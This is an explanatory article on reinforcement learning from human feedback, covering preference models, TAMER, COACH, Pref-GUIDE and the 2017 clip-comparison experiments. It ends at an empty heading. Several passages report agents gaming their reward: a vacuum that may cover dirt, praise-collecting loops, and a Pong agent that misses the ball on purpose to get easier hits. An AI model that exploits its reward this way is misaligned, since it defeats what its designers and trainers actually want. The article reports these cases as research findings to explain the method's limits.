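# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on behaviour

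## Learning a reward from people's judgements of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training artificial agents. People judge an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. The best-known use is in language models, which companies train on people's choices between written replies, but the method was first used on simulated vehicles, robots and agents that play video games. The older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, is still used for work in which people compare behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers often use the two names interchangeably, but treats RLHF as the wider category, which also includes scores, corrections and comments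 in ordinary language.

### The basic terms

A robot that clears a table after dinner is an agent, which is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step. Perhaps ten times a second, it receives a camera image and the angles of its joints, and sends a command to its motors. The rule that picks the command is its policy. Policies are now usually neural networks, and their choices may be partly random. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions from the start of the job to its end. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper closes around a wine glass.

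A reward function gives each step a number. A designer might award 1 for each plate that reaches the dishwasher, and subtract 5 for each broken glass and 0.01 for every step, so that the robot does not dawdle. The return is the sum over the whole trajectory. A run of 200 steps that delivers six plates and breaks one glass has a return of 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, while a slower run of 300 steps with the same six plates and no breakage has 6 − 3 = 3. The sum within a single segment is the partial return, which ignores whatever came before and whatever follows. The value of a situation is the expected return from there onwards. A robot with five glasses balanced on one plate may have broken nothing yet, so its partial return looks fine, but the value of its situation is poor. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, the discount, so that a plate now counts for more than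 a plate in ten minutes.)

Reinforcement learning algorithms run the policy repeatedly and adjust it to raise the expected return. They need a reward at every step, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says they need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Nobody can score every step for that long, so most of these methods train a reward model, a reward function learned from a modest number of human judgements, to supply the rewards when no person is watching.

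### Why not write the reward down, or show the robot what to do?

The reward in the example is a bad one because it does not penalise the robot for taking a plate from a guest who is still eating. If the count comes from a camera, there is also no penalty for a glass that breaks out of view. The designer can fix these flaws, but each fix has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and "the table is clear and everyone is happy with how it happened" is hard to write in terms of pixels and joint angles. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, and so may cover the dirt up.

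They list three other difficulties. A reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Several aims may need to be weighed against one another when nobody knows the right weights. And some events should carry an infinite penalty, such as the death of the patient in a simulated cancer treatment that several early researchers used as a test problem. Infinite numbers break the standard algorithms, so someone has to choose a finite penalty, and the designers of the simulation chose −60. Hand-written rewards work well for tasks that already come with a number, such as games that keep score, but clearing a table has no such number.

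The obvious alternative is to learn from demonstrations. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's actions; in inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain them. Both require someone who can perform the task with the robot's body. Most people can clear a table, but few could do it through a seven-jointed arm with two fingers, and the less a machine resembles a human, the harder this gets. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were considering robot swarms, where the target behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what each robot should do. An expert can still judge which of two performances is better. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such an expert to a sports coach, who can give an athlete useful feedback without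 being able to perform as well.

Demonstrations have problems even when they are available. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same demonstration, that a learner struggles to surpass its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. But a good demonstration carries far more information than a yes-or-no judgement.

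### What people see, what they answer, and what the answer means

A designer who wants to train an agent from judgements has three things to settle.

One design choice is how much behaviour to show a person at once. A single step is the easiest to learn from, because the judgement applies to exactly one action, but judging step by step is tedious, and a still picture of a gripper near a glass tells a person very little. A whole trajectory gives all the context but leaves unclear which of its several hundred steps led to a favourable judgement. Segments of a trajectory are a compromise. Where the segments start also matters. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* uses pairs of segments that begin in the same situation, so that any difference comes from what the agent did or from luck. This requires a simulator that can return to a chosen situation. Without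 one, a robot clearing a table may look better in one clip only because it started with fewer plates.

Designers can ask people to score one behaviour, choose between two, or rank several. Scores are hard to keep consistent, since a person may give the same behaviour a 7 on Monday and a 6 on Thursday. A comparison needs no fixed scale because the person judges the two behaviours against each other, but the choice conveys at most one bit of information. As *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out, 500 comparisons also require a person to assess twice as many trajectories as 500 ratings, so the counts reported for different methods are not directly comparable. Many designers add an "equally good" button, and some also add a "cannot compare" button. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests ranked lists against pairs, using a vision-language model (a large model that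 takes in images and text and answers in text) in place of the human judge.

The last choice is the preference model, the formula assumed to link a person's hidden reward function to their choices. Without such an assumption, nothing about the reward can be inferred from an answer such as "left". Most papers assume that people choose based on partial return. Others make different assumptions, such as that people choose based on regret, which is how much expected return a segment's actions give up compared with the best possible actions. The same answers can yield a different reward under a different preference model.

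Some methods do not learn a reward. Wirth and colleagues describe some that adjust the policy directly to fit people's preferences, and others that learn only to predict which of two behaviours a person would choose. Since their survey, learning a reward model has become the usual approach.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard preference model comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, where Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. One assumption about consistency is enough to derive it. Write odds(A, B) for the chance that a person chooses segment A over segment B, divided by the chance that the person chooses B. Now suppose that odds multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they choose A over C at 6 to 1. Pick any segment Z as a reference point and define the score of a segment as R(A) = log odds(A, Z). Logarithms turn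 products into sums, so

log odds(A, B) = R(A) − R(B),

and solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

So far this would serve equally well for wines. What ties it to reinforcement learning is a further assumption, that the score of a segment is its partial return:

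R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ),

where r is the reward function, s a situation, a an action and k the number of steps. Christiano and colleagues used this form in 2017, and it is still the starting point in *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper from October 2026.

Suppose two 20-step clips of the robot have partial returns of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring clip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88% of the time. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every step raises the returns to 13 and 11, but the difference is still 2 and the prediction stays the same. Comparisons of equally long segments therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues normalise their learned rewards to an average of zero.

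The choice of zero point can affect both the predictions and the robot's behaviour. If one clip had 20 steps and the other 16, adding 0.5 to the reward for each step would turn total rewards of 3 and 1 into 13 and 9, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip would rise to 0.98. If the robot can end the job itself, it may get the most reward by wiping for ever when each step earns an extra 0.5, or by stopping at once when each step earns 0.5 less. Comparisons of clips of equal length fit both rewards equally well.

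Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the predicted choices. Doubling the clips' rewards from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, for example, raises the predicted probability that people prefer the first clip from 0.88 to 0.98. The scale of the learned reward therefore reflects how reliably people choose, not how much they care. If everyone notices both a chipped saucer and a burnt-down kitchen, the two can receive similar penalties.

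### The loss

Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning. Given a set of answers, the program looks for the parameters that make those answers most probable. The probability of all the answers together is a product; taking its logarithm and flipping the sign turns it into a sum to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A) ].

The sum runs over all judged pairs. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for "equally good". The sum usually leaves out pairs that the person could not compare.

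If two clips have partial returns of 3 and 1, choosing the clip with 3 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and choosing the other adds 2.13. The program then changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the loss gradient for each clip's partial return equals the gap between the person's answer and the prediction, so it is 0.12 after the expected choice and 0.88 after the unexpected one. This gradient is the same for the reward at every step of a clip, because the formula contains only the sum of those rewards. Suppose a person preferred a clip in which the gripper approached the glass slowly and a lamp happened to be on. The reward model can learn which of the two mattered only from other pairs, in which slowness and the lit lamp do not occur together.

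The model has a known weakness with large gaps. If people always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between A and B grows. The formula also gives mistakes almost no chance when the gap is wide, but people occasionally press the wrong key even in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps it at 0.95, however wide the gap.

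Once the reward model has been fitted, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on it. People then judge some of the new policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues note a mismatch between fitting the reward model to comparisons and training the agent to maximise its output. A model that predicts nearly every choice in the data may still be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest.

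### Before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and their co-authors had a program try each available action in a situation, follow the current policy to the end, and rank the actions by how the trials went. The rankings came from simulation, not from a person. They developed this approach further in 2012. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked with whole trajectories. In *APRIL*, their 2012 algorithm, the agent gives one performance per round and the expert says whether it beats the best so far. The algorithm describes each performance by the share of time the agent spent in each cluster of similar sensor and motor readings, weights the clusters to fit the expert's rankings, and picks the next policy to show by how much the expert's choice is likely to gain. It was tested on two small problems,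 a weak car that has to rock its way up a hill and a cancer treatment problem, and took about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert's demonstration and needed only seven rounds for the car and two for the cancer treatment.

Also in 2012, Wilson and colleagues cut the trajectories into shorter segments, ten steps long in most of their tasks. They assumed that the expert prefers whichever segment is closer to what an ideal policy would have done, and they used the normal distribution in place of Bradley–Terry's logistic curve. On the car problem, it took more than 500 random questions to match the results of 50 selected ones. But the experts in both 2012 papers were programs that applied a fixed rule, and the policies were small, with between 12 and 397 adjustable numbers. The results make it plausible that a few dozen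 answers can teach a policy a lot, but they are weak evidence about people who are tired or distracted. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human judges on a larger scale, along with deep neural networks.

### How abstract is a preference?

Two people can choose the same clip for different reasons, for example because one liked that particular movement and the other likes careful robots in general. The abstractness of a preference is how broadly it is interpreted, from a preference for one action in one situation to a preference for a quality or rule that covers many.

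| Level | A preference about clearing the table | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | With this glass just above the tray, lower it further before letting go | One moment |
| Clip | This two-second reach for the glass rather than that one | One short stretch of behaviour |
| Outcome | All glasses whole and some crumbs left, rather than no crumbs and a broken glass | Every way of reaching that end |
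| Quality | Careful handling rather than hasty handling | Other objects, other tables, other tasks |
| Rule | Never take a plate from someone who is still eating | Every case that meets the condition, including cases no clip has shown |

Abstractness is separate from the length of what people watch. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar distinction between granularity, which ranges from a step to a segment to a whole episode, and abstraction, which for them concerns whether people judge raw recordings or descriptive features of them. A person can watch two seconds of video and choose by an abstract criterion, such as carefulness, or watch a whole evening's work and judge it only by a concrete one, such as whether the last glass broke.

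The Bradley–Terry formula does not include a person's reason for preferring one behaviour to another. Each choice enters the loss only as a difference between two sums of rewards. The reward model may therefore learn to track carefulness or just slow movement near glass, depending on which pairs people saw and what its inputs allow it to distinguish.

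## Praise and criticism of single actions as they happen

An agent can learn from a person who watches it work and signals approval or disapproval of each action, much as people train dogs. This method doesn't require clips, paired comparisons or replays, but the signals arrive after a delay and their meaning shifts as the agent improves.

### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which trainers had two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. A model, written Ĥ(s, a), predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. After each signal h, the program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). If the trainer presses neither key, the model doesn't change, because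 the trainer may be content or may have stopped watching.

The agent needs no separate scheme for trying new actions. If the table-clearing robot keeps dropping glasses onto the tray and the trainer keeps disapproving, the approval it predicts for dropping them eventually falls below the approval it predicts for some other action, and the robot tries that action instead. This fails when there are good actions the trainer does not know about.

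A live trainer needs at least 0.2 seconds to react and, unlike someone marking a recording, cannot pause the action, so a fast agent may have moved on by then. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over several recent steps. Each step's share, called its credit, is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. In Mountain Car, the problem of the weak car on a hill, an action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The step before it began 0.3 seconds before the key press, and 0.1 seconds of it fall within the 0.4-second range, so its credit is 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each.

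The program describes each step by a list of numbers, its features fₜ, and blends the lists using the credits cₜ as weights:

f̄ = Σ cₜ fₜ,  w ← w + α (h − w · f̄) f̄.

Here w holds the model's parameters, w · f̄ is its prediction for the blend, and α sets the size of the correction. Some credit always goes to the wrong steps, but the trainer's later signals can correct this.

### Why the agent does not add up the praise

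Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the key presses as rewards and look for the policy with the largest total. TAMER chooses each action using only the feedback it predicts for that action. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer's feedback already takes later consequences into account. For example, someone may approve when the robot turns towards the kitchen because the dishwasher is there.

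A learner that adds up the signals can also learn the wrong behaviour. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. People responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded as −1 to +1. They then added up the responses for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and averaged +1.20. A dog that maximised its total reward would therefore keep repeating the loop and never enter the house. Most people also expected dogs to take future feedback into account, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

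Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and attribute it to people's tendency to praise more than they criticise. It is especially troublesome in tasks that end at a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise. Most earlier projects that added up human rewards discounted future rewards much more steeply than usual, which limits the problem.

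TAMER learned quickly. In Tetris, where an action is the placement of one piece, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. An algorithm that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines by that point and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. But programs that played thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most TAMER trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought the agent could get no better. They had also had two practice runs, so the human effort was greater than three games. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER stayed ahead of a well-tuned standard algorithm for five episodes, and then the two were about level.

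### COACH: praise that depends on how the agent is doing

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). People watched a dog cross a grid three times and scored every step from −50 to 50. The route varied from dog to dog on the first two crossings, but on the third every dog took the same detour, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. The first step of that third crossing scored +9.8 on average if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the same detour before, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

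MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a signal is better modelled as an advantage than as a fixed reward. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the value of the situation under that policy. (Regret, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's current habits.)

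The dog experiment supports this only loosely. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. Yet people gave it the lowest score of all. They seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past behaviour and partly against the route in the instructions. But a fixed reward fits the results even less well, because it cannot explain why one group praised the same step that the others criticised.

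Suppose the table-clearing robot is holding a glass above the tray. Its expected return is 4 if it lowers the glass fully before letting go, 2 if it lowers it halfway, and −1 if it drops it. If the rest of its behaviour stays the same, the advantages are as follows.

| What the robot nearly always does | Value of the situation | Lower fully | Lower halfway | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | −1 | +5 | +3 | 0 |
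| Lower halfway | 2 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| Lower fully | 4 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

Lowering the glass all the way earns strong praise at first and none once it is routine. Lowering it halfway earns praise, then silence, then criticism. Animal trainers deliberately do much the same. They reward rough attempts until the animal makes them reliably, then reward only better ones.

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", is an algorithm that expects signals of this kind. It has no reward model. Each signal f changes the policy directly:

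θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) for the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) for the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the other way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving more signals. If f equals the advantage, these updates follow the gradient of expected return on average. In COACH, the person takes the place of the critic, a component of many reinforcement learning algorithms that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected.

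COACH deals with delay by matching each signal to the step the agent took a fixed time earlier. It also keeps a fading record of recent steps, called an eligibility trace, so that one signal can affect many of them. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, this time was set to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The weight on past steps halved in just under half a second for +1 and −1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so one press of +4 could reward a whole performance.

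Under COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts. The comparison was not neutral, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the techniques that COACH is designed for. But MacGlashan and colleagues also isolated a fault in TAMER. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a rapid burst of approvals, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it stayed still, so the trainer gave it a single approval, and it drove off. The approval was smaller than TAMER's model had predicted, so the prediction for staying fell below the prediction for driving. A trainer whose praise naturally tapers off could undo good behaviour in this way. Under COACH, any approval of staying makes staying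 more likely.

The same paper compared the algorithms on a small grid, with a program giving the signals. Each algorithm did best with the kind of signal it was designed for. Ordinary Q-learning, which adds up rewards, did best with a fixed task reward, TAMER with marks for correct actions, and COACH with advantages. When the program gave advantages, 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. COACH also did well with marks for correct actions, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand how a trainer will behave.

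In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH leaves the discount out of its updates, so with task rewards or right-or-wrong marks it can settle on a policy that gives too much weight to distant rewards. They restored the discount and proved that the new version converges for both of those signals and for advantages, provided the trainer is consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

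### Pref-GUIDE: turning live scores into comparisons

If people's standards change, a model that learns to predict their raw scores is learning from inconsistent data. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for this inconsistency in data from an earlier experiment, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), and tried to remove it. In that experiment, 50 adults with no training in the tasks scored agents continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. The agents played a version of Atari Bowling, searched for treasure in a maze they could only partly see, and chased a hider in a game of hide-and-seek. Each person scored Bowling for five minutes and each of the other tasks for ten.

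GUIDE shifts the scores back by two seconds for Bowling and one second for the other tasks. The researchers chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves. GUIDE adds each score to the task's reward and trains the agent on the total over time. In the maze and in hide-and-seek, the agent can't gain by walking in circles to collect praise while the person is scoring, because every step subtracts 1 from the reward and the scores run from −1 to 1. After the person leaves, a model trained to predict the scores supplies them instead.

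Ji and Chen ran short stretches of play, three images each, through an image-recognition network and plotted them so that similar stretches lay close together. Neighbouring stretches often had very different scores, especially in the maze and in hide-and-seek. They also picked out pairs of stretches that looked almost identical but came at least 100 steps apart, and one evaluator had given the two stretches quite different scores in many of these pairs. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting results later. The pictures fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the evaluator's attention had drifted or the delay had varied. Three images also do not show how long the agent had been stuck in a corner, which is a good reason to score the same movement differently.

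Pref-GUIDE Individual assumes that a person's standard holds steady for about five seconds. It compares every pair among the ten consecutive scored stretches in that time, producing 45 comparisons. The higher-scoring stretch is preferred, but a gap under 5% of the scoring range counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.62 and 0.55 would tie. These comparisons train a Bradley–Terry reward model. If a person becomes stricter over ten minutes, the early and late scores no longer contradict each other, because the method never compares them directly. It also loses any real information in the difference between minute one and minute nine.

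A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one reward model per person, and all 50 models vote on each pair. The average vote becomes a label between 0 and 1, and a final model learns from these labels.

The agents then trained without human input, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks. With the 15 evaluators who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the maze, so comparisons alone did not make up for poor scoring. Voting did best overall, and in the maze and hide-and-seek it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. But it used 50 people's scores while GUIDE used one person's, so some of its lead may come from having more data. A single model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons is a fairer test, and it did better than voting in Bowling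 but worse in the two harder tasks.

### What approval of one action leaves out

A judgement of a single action is the least abstract kind of feedback. The trainer's aims affect it, but the agent receives only the verdict. When someone praises a dog for a step along the path, the aim might be to reach the house, to spare the flowers, or both. Ho and colleagues found that trainers given identical instructions differed in what they praised. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct steps, while another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. The second group was expressing a more general rule about where dogs may walk, which a learner would miss if it treated each signal as meaning "correct step".

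This matters when circumstances change. If the owner moves the dishwasher to the opposite wall, a reward for every plate that reaches it still makes sense. A TAMER model trained in the old kitchen would keep predicting approval for turning left, unless its features described where the dishwasher was. Knox and Stone similarly noted in 2014 that a learner that looks far ahead can learn a goal and work out the steps itself, while one that looks only at the next action needs the trainer to supply them. They got a far-sighted learner to work by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. But when the agent updated its estimates for nearby situations more often than for distant ones, as it might have to in a larger task, the surplus of praise caused problems again.

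It is even harder to tell what a trainer wants from advantages. In the robot example, lowering a glass halfway gets a signal of +3, 0 or −2, depending on the robot's habits at the time. Without a record of those habits, nobody could tell from the signals whether the trainer likes the glass being lowered halfway. The size of a signal still shows which corrections the trainer thinks are urgent.

All these methods also rely on the trainer to see within a second or two what an action will lead to. Knox and Stone left open what to do when behaviour is hidden or its results come late. For example, if a robot stacks wet plates neatly, the trainer will approve straight away. If the stack slides over ten minutes later, these methods will apply the trainer's criticism to whatever the robot is doing by then.

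## Choosing between two-second clips of robots and Atari games

Comparing recorded clips removes the delay, because the person does not have to keep up with the agent and nobody has to guess which moment a key press was about. The agent can also practise when no one is watching. A COACH robot learns only while its trainer is there, which is fine for two minutes of ball-following but impractical for an Atari game, where learning a good policy can take thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind designed their 2017 system for tasks that need this much practice.

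### Acting, asking and fitting

Three processes run at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A question-asking process picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. A fitting process adjusts the reward model to the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and passes the new version to the agent.

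If the table-clearing robot learned this way, the first clips would show its arm waving about, and the person would prefer whichever clip happened to show the gripper moving nearer to a plate. A day later the robot could carry plates, so the person would be judging spills and chipped rims instead. The same movement might therefore earn a different reward from one day to the next. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms because these tolerate a changing reward fairly well.

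The researchers also asked for more comparisons early in training. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and after two million steps of training they requested comparisons half as often as at the start. For Atari, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of clumsy play did not crowd out new ones.

### Four answers and an allowance for slips

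People could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per question.

The reward model also makes the allowance for one random answer in ten that lowered the earlier prediction from 0.88 to about 0.84. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up from the same two companies, write it as

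P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05,

where P is the Bradley–Terry prediction.

The allowance matters more when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the robot sets down a plate in one clip and drops a tray of glasses in the other, the gap in partial return is 10, and the person hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the answer adds 10 to the loss, and the loss gradient for each partial return is almost 1, the maximum. With the allowance, the answer adds only 3 to the loss and the gradient is below 0.001, so the mistake has almost no effect. Ibarz and colleagues later measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their contractors. The allowance assumes that 10% of answers are random, and half of those would be wrong, so it corresponds to a 5% mistake rate, the bottom of that range.

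### Asking where the reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The samples were drawn with replacement, so an answer could appear in a sample more than once or not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the three models' rescaled outputs. The models tend to agree only where the answers determine what the reward should be.

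The program uses this to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models put the chance of "left" at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is worth asking about. If all three put it at 0.5, the average is the same but the predictions don't vary, and the person's answer would probably do little to improve the models.

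There is little good evidence for asking people about the pairs of clips on which the reward predictors disagree most, though the idea sounds sensible. In tests by Christiano and colleagues, this rule did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random and dropped it because it slowed down the reward model's updates. Rahtz, a programmer who rebuilt the system as a side project, also got more successful runs with random clips. In the notes to the code, *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz suggests that the rule may pick too many strange clips and too few ordinary ones.

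Disagreement is still the most common rule of its kind, according to Zhou and Biyik (2026) in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They favour information gain, the number of bits an answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. Suppose two models put the chance of "left" at 0.5 and 0.7 for one pair of clips, and at 0.79 and 0.99 for another. The predictions are 0.2 apart both times, so disagreement ranks the pairs equally. But the expected information is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, because chance has less influence on the person's answer to the second.

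### Seven hundred comparisons for a robot

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. These tasks already have hand-written rewards, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. The standard versions stop when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so the researchers replaced the stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also dropped the usual penalty for using too much force at the joints, because force isn't visible in a video.

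For comparison, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated judge, a program that always chooses the clip with the higher hidden reward. Human answers were usually between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful, depending on the task. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the hidden reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward. For example, a shaped reward for clearing tables would give the robot a small reward for closing its gripper round a plate, before the plate reached the dishwasher.

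Human answers clearly worked better than simulated ones for training Ant, a four-legged robot. Contractors were instructed to check first whether the robot was upright, and only then how fast it moved. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Some of the credit should therefore go to the researchers who wrote the instructions, which gave the contractors a somewhat different goal from the simulated judge's.

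Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on robots and three on Atari. One of the authors also stood in for the contractors on two of the eight robot tasks. A single run is weak evidence in this field. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports that he repeated a successful run three times on a very easy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and it succeeded only once. Small gaps between human and simulated answers on any one task could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that several hundred comparisons are enough for simple robot movements, because that finding held across the eight tasks.

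### Atari: 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results

For seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The clips contained about 275,000 steps, roughly 0.5% of the 50 million steps the agent took. Five hours of work at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and a day of computing cost about $25. Contractors first played the game for five minutes, since short clips make little sense to someone who has never seen the game. The researchers blacked out the score so that the reward model could not read it.

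Training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mistakes, differences between contractors, and uneven working hours, which bunched the answers around a few stages of training.

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on contractors' choices between clips beat one that the researchers trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, but the contractors favoured clips in which the car was making progress towards overtaking. Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action and could manage without this help. They compared its average scores with those from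 2017, and all the answers in this comparison came from simulated judges.

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 answers | DQN, 6,800 answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The 2017 agent that learned from people never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. The same algorithm scored 13,000 with simulated answers about clips of the same length, so the clips contain enough information for a judge that never gets confused. In the 2018 study, which also gave the agent demonstrations by an expert player, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones. The human-trained reward model missed fine distinctions,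 such as whether the agent had covered one block or two, but its totals over a thousand steps followed the score well. It is hard to tell how much of the 2017 failure was due to confusion and how much was due to one unlucky run.

Human feedback can also mislead an agent. In the 2018 Pong experiment, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about winning the point. The agent sometimes let the ball go past because play then restarted with a ball that was easy to hit.

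### Backflips, and other tasks without a score

The method is most useful where no reward exists, so Christiano and colleagues also used it to teach three new behaviours. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged runner learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

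During the hour of judging, the backflipping robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended mostly on height. The robot trained with this reward did flip, but much less gracefully than the one trained on human judgments.

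The authors gave all the feedback for these new behaviours themselves, and the only measure of success was how the videos looked. This shows that a person can teach something that is hard to put in a formula, but not that someone who has never heard of reward models could do it in an hour. Later researchers have often done the same. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the authors themselves judged 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, as did Adikari, Peng and colleagues in *LEMUR* (2026), with 50-step clips.

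### Taking the system apart

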